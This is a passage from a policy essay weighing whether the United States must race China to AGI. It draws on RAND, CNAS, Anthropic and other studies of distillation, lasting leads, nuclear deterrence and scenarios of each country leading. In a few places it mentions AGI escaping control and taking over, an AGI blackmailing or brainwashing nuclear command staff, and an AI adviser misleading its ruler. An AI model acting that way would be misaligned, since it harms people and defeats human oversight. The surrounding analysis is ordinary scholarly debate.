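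Spending supports this. Stanford puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and Chinese private investment at $12.4 billion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion for 2026 alone. China is far from that figure even when we include the tens of billions of dollars its government has put into AI and chips, which Stanford's figures leave out. Chinese developers may soon find it easier to raise money. In its assessment of Z.ai's model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) notes that the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months after it went public. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

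Beijing's recent decisions are harder to interpret. The government was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington approved the sales. It would probably have taken every chip it could get if it expected AGI within two years, so its choice to protect Huawei from Nvidia makes more sense as preparation for a contest lasting decades. Chinese courts have also ruled against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI. The rulings suggest worry about unemployment, but they have little bearing on what DeepSeek may build.

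The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 are better evidence that AI is becoming a security matter. They would cover 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. But they would exempt anything already made public, and China has let its companies give away very strong models. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball attributes that openness mostly to "strategic blindness". Chinese leaders probably would not have let Moonshot give Kimi K3 to everyone, including the Pentagon, if they believed it was a step toward dominating the world.

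Some Chinese founders, such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, aim to build AGI. Xi doesn't need to share that aim as long as he lets them work. But they would need far more compute, and would probably depend on the state or on giants such as Alibaba to get it. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more interested in AGI.

If the United States held back, China would probably keep developing AI, with a few companies aiming for AGI and a government that mainly wants useful products. Chinese developers could still reach AGI, because better coding and research assistants are steps toward it, but more slowly than with a crash program. An American halt might also change Beijing's plans, because Chinese leaders might take it as a sign that AGI is dangerous or as a chance to win the race.

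### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

A follower can save effort just by knowing that something works. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, academics came close to reproducing it, though DeepMind had published only limited information about it.

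A follower can copy the leader's ideas, and distillation also lets it use the leader's model to train its own. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model remove errors from the training data or grade the weaker model's work, so that the weaker model can train on problems it couldn't grade correctly itself. Many companies do this legally with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that use false accounts to do it with American models.

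Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there is strong evidence of this. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. One outside researcher estimates that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of words. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, compares this with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its questions to it within 24 hours. The trouble these companies took suggests that the practice helps them.

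It is much harder to measure how much distillation helps. Remler and Hayum explain that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Epoch AI offers a "weak" guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If that is right, distillation could explain much of why China is months behind, when one would expect it to be years behind given its compute.

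Distillation also has limits. A small model can't learn everything a large one has learned. When developers used DeepSeek-R1 to train versions of another model, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, not far below R1's 72%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. A model also has to learn some kinds of reasoning by trial and error, which takes additional compute. Most important for premise 1, distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but can't put it ahead.

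Some people see the steadiness of China's lag as further evidence that it depends on American models. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag stays at a few months because copying a new model takes that long, and that independent inventors wouldn't trail so consistently. Epoch AI instead guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese compute has changed little over the years, and that this kept the gap in ability steady. Both explanations fit the record, so the steady lag can't show which is right.

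The evidence from Kimi K3 is also mixed on whether Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges that idea. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since American companies try to stop the public from using their models to attack computers, which leaves less for others to copy. However, Moonshot may simply have used its limited compute on skills that customers pay for.

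If Chinese progress does depend heavily on American progress, the United States could slow both countries by slowing itself, without a treaty. The blogger mtslive makes this case in *America First* but calls it speculation, and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from what American companies have made public. The argument undermines a common position in Washington, because a politician who says that China only copies can't easily also say that it would race ahead once it had nothing new to copy.

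If American companies stopped developing new models, Chinese developers could still learn from the existing ones, so they would lose nothing until they caught up. After that, they would have to choose their own research directions and pay for their own failed experiments. If American companies instead kept improving their models in private, China would lose its source of help while the United States still moved ahead.

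Some results would be strong evidence that Chinese developers don't depend on copying American models. American companies are trying to block distillation and have kept some of their best models from the public. If they succeed and Chinese models still improve as fast as before for a year or so, copying can't have been essential. Chinese developers could also disprove dependence by repeatedly introducing important abilities that no American model had shown. Kimi K3's first place in a web page design contest doesn't qualify, because American models could already design web pages. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens instead, that would be only weak evidence of dependence, because export controls could also be responsible. Ahmed lists them alongside the crackdown on distillation as a source of pressure on Chinese developers.

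China might also find a different way to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a Wuhan trial of "embodied" AI, in which programs learn by acting in real surroundings. Chinese scientists proposed this as a route to AGI in 2021. If it worked, American chips and chatbots would matter less. So far, though, the strongest Chinese models are built much like the American ones.

### How long China would take alone

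Nobody can reliably predict when China would build AGI, but a simple calculation shows what the date depends on. Suppose American companies are two years from AGI at their present pace and stop today. Suppose also that Chinese developers take nine months to match the best current American models, roughly as scaling01 estimates, and then advance at the present American pace, minus whatever share of their progress came from American models. Finally, assume that Beijing neither starts a crash program nor joins the halt.

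| Share of Chinese progress that comes from American models | Time until China has AGI | Longest American halt that still leaves the United States first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years 9 months | 9 months |
| Half | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Four-fifths | 10 years 9 months | 8 years 9 months |

The last column assumes that American companies resume at their old pace and need two more years. If a halt lasted more than nine months, China would have the better models for a while, and the United States would have to overtake it. Few presidents would accept a Chinese lead for several years.

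The top row is hard to believe, given how much effort Chinese companies put into distillation. The bottom row is probably too hopeful, because Chinese researchers have made discoveries of their own. On these assumptions, a reasonable guess is that China would need three to six years.

The guess depends heavily on how close AGI is. If American companies were only six months away, China would need 15 months if none of its progress depended on American work and 21 months if half of it did. Dependence would add only six months because Chinese developers could already copy most of what they needed. A crash program would shorten the wait, and if it doubled the speed of Chinese research after the first nine months, it would make up for losing half of China's progress. A chip shortage could lengthen the wait if AGI needed far more compute than China could gather.

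Premise 1 is therefore probably true of a permanent American ban, because China could take as long as it needed to build AGI. It is a weak objection to a short delay, since on these figures the United States could stop for six months and keep its lead even if none of China's progress came from American models. The United States would lose its lead in a five-year halt unless more than two-thirds of Chinese progress came from the United States, and there is little evidence for a share that large.

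## Whether the first country to AGI would stay ahead

American developers lead Chinese ones by months, and technological leads of that size usually disappear. Premise 2 therefore depends on AGI being different. The usual argument that it would be, which Brose makes, is that better AI helps to build better AI. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* calls this hypothesis the most crucial support for Washington's bet on reaching AGI first. If AI could improve itself and speed up the rest of science, the United States could do without much of its other leverage over China.

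### How a lead of months could grow

Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and on January 1 they build an AI that triples the speed of their research. Chinese companies, working alone, build the same thing on July 1. In those six months the Americans make as much progress as they would once have made in 18, so the gap in ability triples. But Chinese research then speeds up too, and Chinese companies make the same progress in six months, so they stay six months behind.

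Automated research can therefore make a six-month lead matter more without making it longer. If progress keeps accelerating, more of it happens in each half-year, and a country could be unable to compete with a rival only six months ahead. The gap in ability shrinks if the easy discoveries run out and progress slows. The lead itself grows longer only if the leader uses its better AI to get something its rival can't get six months later, such as most of the world's new chips or the ability to disrupt the rival's research.

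The rival could also steal the leader's work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, expects theft to keep other countries close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. That is a serious limit, because if China stole a finished AGI but had a tenth of the chips, its automated researchers would be as good as the American ones, but it could run only about a tenth as many.

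Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the same collection that China might even prefer to come second. As a "fast follower", it could let the United States pay for the pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. CNAS similarly recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

The most careful attempt to work out when a lead would last is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study. It models a leading and a following economy and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Copying and competition tend to close each gap. But the gaps also widen one another, because developers learn how to improve AI from its use, better AI attracts more use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

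In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Call the gap in quality *q* and the gap in use *u*, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, they change each year as follows:

- change in *q* = *a* × *q* + *b* × *u*
- change in *u* = *c* × *q* + *d* × *u*

If each gap would close by itself, *a* and *d* are negative, but the lead still grows if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, *a* × *d* is 0.04. The lead would then grow if *b* and *c* were each 0.3, because *b* × *c* would be 0.09. So a lead could reinforce itself even if AI never sped up AI research. If AI speeds up research enough to make *a* positive, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion, the lead always grows.

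Scarce hardware slows the leader at first but can also protect its lead. A leader that spends its extra income on chips and data centers can use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more, while its poorer rival can't afford to keep up.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. After 20 years, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower in about half of the simulations. In about a fifth, the economies were converging. In the rest, the lead was growing, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

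The length of the head start made little difference to whether the lead lasted. With quick investment, the two economies converged in about 20% of runs whether the head start was three months or 24. Extending the head start from six months to a year raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap only from 53% to 57%. This weakens the case for racing to add a few months to the American lead.

The shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The values of *a* ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion. A hundredfold gap appeared in about 78% of those runs and about 5% of the others. The study therefore supports a lasting lead only if an intelligence explosion is likely.

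Estimates of the lead also depend on how much of the gain from automated research the leader could keep to itself. To set the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed after rivals had copied what they could. Sytsma chose the quarter "for simplicity". Elgan and Brose disagree about whether a lost lead can ever be regained, and the answer depends most on this figure.

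Other assumptions in the model favor a lasting lead: that AGI can replace human labor completely, that nobody loses control of it, and that the feedback stays equally strong for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large gap.

Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's chips and supply chains and slowing its research. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases. With one, it did so in only 12%, but the gap still took about ten years on average to appear. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner similarly thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year and leave other economies far behind within a decade. A rival with nuclear weapons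 would therefore have years to see the gap growing and respond.

### Turning AGI into power

Sytsma cautions that being much richer does not by itself allow a country to coerce others. In the CNAS report, Stokes considers five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth, give one country more influence over the information people see around the world, provide new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or have political effects that strengthen or weaken a country.

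Several of these could hurt the leader. A government that lost control of its AGI could end up worse off than a rival that had none. If people lost their jobs faster than the government could help them, it might be too busy with unrest to exploit its lead abroad. Stokes wants programs to cushion the social effects of AGI, partly to preserve social cohesion.

Some gains would also last longer than others. Extra growth can compound, because it pays for more chips and factories. Influence over information could last if people and businesses found it hard to switch from the AI they were used to. A new weapon keeps its value only until the other side has a counter. In *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas.

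Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically lead to dominance, because somebody has to apply it to particular valuable tasks and it has to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes that may prove unworkable. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about weapons in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even with the factories to build an AGI's drone swarms, an army would have to settle thousands of decisions among people with conflicting interests before it could use them in battle. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on the country's government and society than on the AGI.

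The first country to have AGI might not gain the most from it if AGI takes more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces, as Mueller assumes. If it took five years and China were one year behind, both countries would be adopting AGI for four of those years, and China has more factories to put it in. The main exception is hacking, where the first country might still gain the most.

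### Nuclear weapons

Even a lasting lead might not let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give the example of North Korea, which resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer, ten times the gap that counts as extreme in Sytsma's simulations.

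To escape this stalemate, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so even a superintelligence couldn't give a president reliable odds. A strike that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider even a 95% effective strike a huge gamble, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them.

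The weaker side could also make its nuclear deterrent harder to defeat. It could build decoys, choose routes at random or keep its submarines in inland lakes. A missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into an American port. Aschenbrenner lists countermeasures from better sensors to mouse-sized drones, but he assumes that the weaker side's methods stay much as they are now.

Fearon is less convincing about whether a country could respond in time. Decoys and new submarines take years to build, and a sudden burst of progress in AI could leave a country exposed until they were ready. Rodriguez reports that Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about such "windows of vulnerability". The attacker would also need time to build its sensors and weapons, which shortens the window, but a cyberattack on the enemy's command system might not need much new hardware. Fearon proposes isolating command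 systems from outside networks, but he admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them.

His argument is also less reassuring for most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an army take territory that no nuclear power considers vital, and that China could use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A Chinese lead might therefore be enough to take Taiwan even if it were nowhere near enough to conquer the United States.

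CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because American nuclear deterrence still works. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that AGI would be as revolutionary as many expect. It argues that policymakers who shared this doubt would have little reason for secrecy, a headlong race or a preventive war.

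But they may not agree, and Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can do. Sarah Kreps thinks misjudgments are most likely during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that AGI could later help rivals forecast each other's reactions in a crisis. Her hopes for a faster race depend on each side being able to see roughly how much progress the other has made, but racing gives both a reason to hide it. She also assumed in September 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. Events since have made the longer estimate look doubtful.

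### What to do with a year's lead

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what the United States would do after winning, the part of the plan that Mateusz found missing. In Gwern's scenario, the United States gets AGI a year before China and demonstrates it. Xi declares a national emergency, and Chinese developers, who now know that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it, rush to catch up. Other countries start racing too. The United States has a year to respond.

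If the United States built AGI first, it could hack Chinese AI projects, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and then bomb the ones that broke the ban. It could also sell China access to its AGI, or do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10%. But if China grew just as fast a year later, the United States would have gained only a modest advantage. Keeping a monopoly would mean stopping every other country that tried to build AGI, by force if necessary, and Gwern doubts that the people who want to race would go through with it. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't help if its owners refuse to carry out the only plans that would work.

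The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, a much longer lead than anyone now has in AI. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. As Gwern says, an attack might have kept the monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei offer a deal with China and a coalition of democracies as answers, though China would have reason to distrust both proposals. People who only want to keep China from coming first can reply that leading for a year is better than following. A year might also be enough if AI were improving so fast that China stayed far behind without anyone having to hold it back, but that argument again depends on an intelligence explosion.

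### Sabotage by the country behind

A country that is behind could also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such an attack could work as a deterrent. In the paper's view, other countries would disable a project close to superintelligence whether they feared that its builders would lose control of it or that they would keep control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If both sides expected this, neither would gain by trying for dominance.

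Schmidt and Wang had both helped bring the race argument to Washington, but here they warn against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expect would lead to extreme escalation. If they are right, premise 2 fails even if superintelligence would be decisive, because nobody would be allowed to finish building it.

MAIM would be harder to maintain than nuclear deterrence. A country can retaliate after an obvious nuclear attack, but one that relies on sabotage has to notice a dangerous project and stop it in time. Stokes warns that AGI might not arrive at one visible moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became well enough protected against spies and hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants for American AI would then make a Chinese attack more likely to be military.

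An article from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails altogether if the winner's advantage is vast. A company wouldn't sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a government might take such a risk if winning meant world dominance and the alternative were defeat. In what the article calls the "suicide region", each side would rush out an unfinished, unsafe AGI to keep the other from being first.

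This objection is strong if neither government can stop the other's project. If sabotage works, a government that fears defeat can use it instead of launching an unsafe AGI. But a faster project leaves less time for sabotage, so MAIM is least reliable in the situation the Lowy Institute fears, where both sides are rushing to build AGI. Both arguments depend on AGI being an enormous prize, which Fearon doubts.

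### What would settle the question

The most useful measure of whether an American lead will last is how many months behind China is once AI does most AI research. Fast American progress alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because Chinese developers might be progressing just as fast a few months later. But if China's delay grew from 8 months to 18 after American companies automated their research, that would be strong evidence of a lasting lead, unless tighter chip controls had caused the increase. If the delay stayed the same or shrank, the lead would look temporary, although even a short delay could be dangerous while progress was accelerating.

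Diminishing returns should also show up in the laboratories' own records. If companies keep doubling their automated research and each doubling brings a smaller improvement, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to last long enough to produce Sytsma's hundredfold gaps. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly countries put AI to use, how much of the proceeds they spend on hardware, and how much AI improves through use. A lead could grow through these channels without an intelligence explosion, but more slowly, and the follower would have a much better chance of stopping that growth.

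None of this would show whether nuclear deterrence will hold. The most important evidence would be a navy's ability to reliably track all its rival's missile submarines for months at a time, and a navy with that ability would have strong reason to keep it secret.

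## Scenarios of controllable AGI under Chinese and under American leadership

Suppose that one country gets AGI well before the other, that the AGI obeys its controllers, and that the lead lasts for years. According to premise 3, the world would then be much worse off if that country were China rather than the United States. Testing this requires describing both worlds in enough detail to compare them, which few people have tried to do.

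*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, comes closest to offering matched scenarios of Chinese and American leadership. It sorts eight futures by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives.

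In two of the close races, governments keep control of their AGIs. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and keep chips from their rivals. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGIs and compete over Taiwan, the South China Sea and foreign customers. Pavel and colleagues count the second outcome as a gain for America's adversaries, because the United States loses its initial advantage.

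Four other scenarios have no winner. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that political radicals and criminals have it too. In "The AGI Coup", the machines escape control and take over. In "The Corked Bottle", an accident frightens governments into a treaty, but the United States and China both evade it. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is about what China might do to stop an American lead. Only "The New '90s" and "Authoritarian Advantage" have one country far ahead and AGI under control.

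### The New '90s

In this scenario, American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with the federal government. The technology favors attackers because it is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them. The government therefore decides to control AI development directly instead of letting AGI spread widely. Other countries get AGI more than a year later and are years behind in putting it to use. Pavel and colleagues suggest this gap could arise because export controls kept China short of chips, tight security kept spies out of American laboratories, or foreign developers found no method that needs less compute.

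American AGIs then speed up research in materials, biology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The economy grows enormously, and the military benefits compound. The United States decides who may use the most advanced AGI and how to share the gains. At home, officials and companies find policies that prevent serious social disruption, and AGI does not undermine the government's legitimacy. Rivals are too weak to challenge any of this.

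The story stops there, without describing what the United States does with so much power. Pavel and colleagues suggest some historical parallels, which they admit are weak. One is the 1990s, when no country could match the United States after the Soviet collapse. That lead did little to free people in China. The CCP had sent the army against protesters in 1989, and ten years later it still governed a country that had become much richer.

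Another parallel is Britain's head start in the industrial revolution, which shows that a country can be much freer than its rivals and still use a technological lead to bully them. Britain had a parliament and a lively press when it went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Its steamships easily beat the Chinese war junks.

### Authoritarian Advantage

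The Chinese scenario assumes that AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democratic ones, because authoritarian governments can deploy it quickly from the center and contain the trouble this causes. In this scenario, China leads mainly in using AGI throughout business and society. Pavel and colleagues do not specify whether Chinese models are better than American ones.

In one scenario, authoritarian leaders use automated surveillance to control information, map who knows whom, and repress selected dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. China's investments in industrial robots pay off, and loyal AIs replace low-skilled workers. China also gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute.

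Meanwhile, in the United States and allied countries, disinformation destroys trust in institutions, automation puts many people out of work, and inequality and polarization lead to unrest. Washington has less money and attention for the rest of the world. It also tries to end its dependence on Chinese factories by protecting American industry and bringing manufacturing home, which raises costs, slows growth and strains relations with allies whose economies depend on China.

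This scenario is bleak, but no country conquers another. China doesn't disarm the United States or invade Taiwan. Most of the harm to Americans comes from unemployment, disinformation and protectionism, all of which could also occur if the United States had the world's best AGI.

### The dictator's dilemma

Pavel and colleagues give several reasons why AGI might favor dictators. It would make surveillance far more powerful, and democracies might adopt it more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation. A less familiar reason is that AGI might solve the "dictator's dilemma", an idea they take from Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. The dilemma is that people who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about what they think and whether his policies work.

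China has suffered from this. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took its share of grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

An AI adviser would have no career to protect. It could compare the harvest reports with satellite photographs, rail shipments and electricity use, and tell the leader which officials were lying. He could also ask it embarrassing questions in private. Pavel and colleagues think such an adviser could by itself make authoritarian governments considerably more stable and better at making decisions.

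They describe the adviser as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", but a loyal adviser is truthful only if the ruler wants the truth. In 1959 Mao's defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao, who purged him. An AGI that did what Mao wanted might have falsely told him that the harvest was good. The engineers training the adviser might also not dare to reward it for telling Xi that he was wrong. It would still rely on frightened officials for any information that cameras and sensors couldn't check.

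If the adviser did work, it would have some benefits for the people under the dictator's rule. A better-informed Mao might have stopped taking grain from starving villages. Foreigners might benefit too. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick victory when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, and an honest forecast might have deterred him. But the adviser would also detect discontent early and help the regime last longer. Democratic leaders would probably gain less from such an adviser, because reporters and political opponents already tell them when they are failing. A truthful AGI could therefore remove one practical advantage democracies have over dictatorships.

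### The two worlds side by side

Pavel and colleagues make repression central to the Chinese scenario but assume it is absent from the American one. They don't explain what would stop the American government from spying on its own citizens, which it could easily do with direct control of an AGI that excels at hacking. They also leave out what would happen to people in China under an American lead. The CCP would presumably still be in power, with older AI that was still good enough for surveillance.

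In both scenarios, the leading country gains influence abroad. China sells its technology widely, including tools that help other rulers watch their citizens. The United States limits access to its technology and distributes the benefits as it chooses. A democratic government in Africa would be dependent in either case, though it might prefer to depend on the United States. A dictator might well prefer China, which would be bad for his subjects.

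Employment shows how much the scenarios depend on their assumptions. AGI automates work in both, yet the United States has high unemployment when China leads and no serious disruption when the United States leads. Coming second does not explain this difference. A leading country might lose jobs sooner, because its companies would have the better machines first. It would have more money to help the unemployed, but it would still have to choose to spend it on them. The scenarios do not describe what happens to the Chinese workers whom loyal AIs replace.

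America's alliances weaken under a Chinese lead, largely because of American protectionism, but they don't clearly thrive under an American lead either. In "The New '90s", the United States relies far less on the rest of the world for AI and controls other countries' access to it. Allies would gain from American growth and protection, but they would have less to bargain with. They do better in the coalition scenario, because the United States needs their chip industries and markets. In that scenario AGI favors neither attackers nor defenders, so Washington has less reason to keep it under direct control. How the United States treated its allies might therefore depend partly on whether AGI helped attackers more than defenders.

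Military power grows in the scenario of an American lead, but "Authoritarian Advantage," the scenario of a Chinese lead, does not mention Chinese weapons. Many Americans would expect military power to get the most attention there. Senator Coons worried about better Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks, but the scenario includes neither. It is therefore not evidence of what a militarily dominant China would do.

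### Why this is not a fair test

"The New '90s" and "Authoritarian Advantage" differ in the condition of American society as well as in which country leads. A better outcome in one scenario therefore can't be attributed to the leading country alone.

A fair test would need two more scenarios. In the first, China would lead while the United States managed automation well, kept its markets open and stayed on good terms with its allies. The United States would lose foreign customers and some influence, but it would still be a rich democracy with nuclear weapons. In the second, the United States would lead while millions of Americans lost their jobs and stopped trusting their institutions. A frightened government would have an excuse for surveillance and the best tools for it, and a small group would be more likely to seize power. Life might be harder for Americans in the second scenario than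 in the first.

Another problem is the assumption that AGI favors autocracy. If AGI makes dictatorships more stable and open societies harder to govern, it would do so whichever country built it first. China could benefit once it had its own AGI, and American democracy would be under strain even while the United States was ahead. Pavel and colleagues themselves recall that many Western intellectuals once feared Soviet central planning might outperform markets, a fear that had proved unfounded by 1991.

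They don't present the pair as a controlled comparison. They chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, because even an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for. They drafted the scenarios from published work, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They warn that the results may overemphasize technical matters, since most of the interviewees were AI experts. The experts generally disliked the question of whether the United States would simply "win" or "lose", and expected large changes with very mixed effects.

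The scenarios are useful for finding assumptions to check, but they can't show how much worse a Chinese lead would be. After allowing for the unfair comparison, the main remaining differences are in how the two governments would use surveillance and what they would sell abroad.

### An American lead that frightens China

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins much like "The New '90s", with the United States pulling ahead and its chip controls working. But here the Chinese government concludes that it is about to fall behind forever, that the loss of chips is severely damaging its economy, and that its hold on power is weakening. It takes radical action, perhaps threatening to seize Taiwan by force, and the crisis could escalate out of control.

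The two scenarios differ mainly in how China reacts. In "The New '90s", rivals are too weak to resist, and Pavel and colleagues don't describe what China does while it can see the danger and is still strong enough to act. An American official can't assume the pleasant scenario, so any estimate of the value of an American lead has to include some chance of a war over Taiwan.

It is hard to judge how large this chance is from the precedents they cite. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because its leaders preferred war to slow decline under American sanctions. This is the closest parallel, since Japan was the weaker side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, much stronger countries acted against weaker ones, so these cases better illustrate what the United States might do to China. Pavel and colleagues also note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has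 nuclear weapons and a lot of foreign trade to lose. Its nuclear weapons make foreign domination less likely, so China has less reason to be desperate, but they also make any war far more dangerous.

China's leaders would act on what they believed about American AGI. American politicians who promise total dominance make Chinese leaders more likely to overestimate the technology.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

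Anthropic wrote its two scenarios to support a set of policies, and both are shorter-term than RAND's. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When American companies release major new models in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

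The American lead then reinforces itself. It makes the United States a more attractive partner, which enlarges the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. Talented researchers move to where the best models are. Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and its overwhelming advantage deters aggression.

That last claim is in tension with "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which chip controls and a growing American lead push China toward aggression. Both could happen in turn. Anthropic describes only the later stage, in which China is deterred because it no longer has a chance, but China might be tempted to act before then.

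In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China has kept its access to American chips by smuggling them, renting them overseas and buying some legally, and its developers have continued to distill American models. The government pushes AI into the economy and the armed forces so effectively that China gets more from slightly weaker models than the United States gets from its own. Chinese military hackers break into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across the Global South, running second-tier models on older chips.

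Neither scenario shows China clearly ahead. In the paper's introduction, Anthropic warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America" and of the best models enabling automated repression. But in its detailed account of the second scenario, Chinese models still trail American ones, and Anthropic gives no specifics about repression inside China. The harm comes from hacking, faster adoption and cheap exports. If those are the dangers, the United States could reduce them by securing its infrastructure and putting its own AI to better use, even without a longer lead.

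The favorable scenario also offers limited help to Chinese citizens. A two-year lag in mid-2028 would leave the CCP with AI about as good as the best American models of mid-2026. Those included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic uses as an example of dangerous capability. Anthropic expects the best AI, shaped by democratic values, to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. That is believable for countries that would otherwise buy Chinese systems, but much less so for China, where the government can use Chinese models that obey it.

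### When China has AGI and the United States does not

In his AGI report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes treats China getting AGI first as one of four possible phases, whereas most advocates of racing treat it as the final outcome. First both countries pursue AGI, then one is close to getting it, then only one has it, and finally both do.

For the third phase, with China ahead, Stokes wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the Chinese AGI. If that worked, China might soon lose its advantage, because the United States has far more chips and could run many more copies of the AGI than China could. But the theft might fail, and China would have strong reasons to guard its AGI closely.

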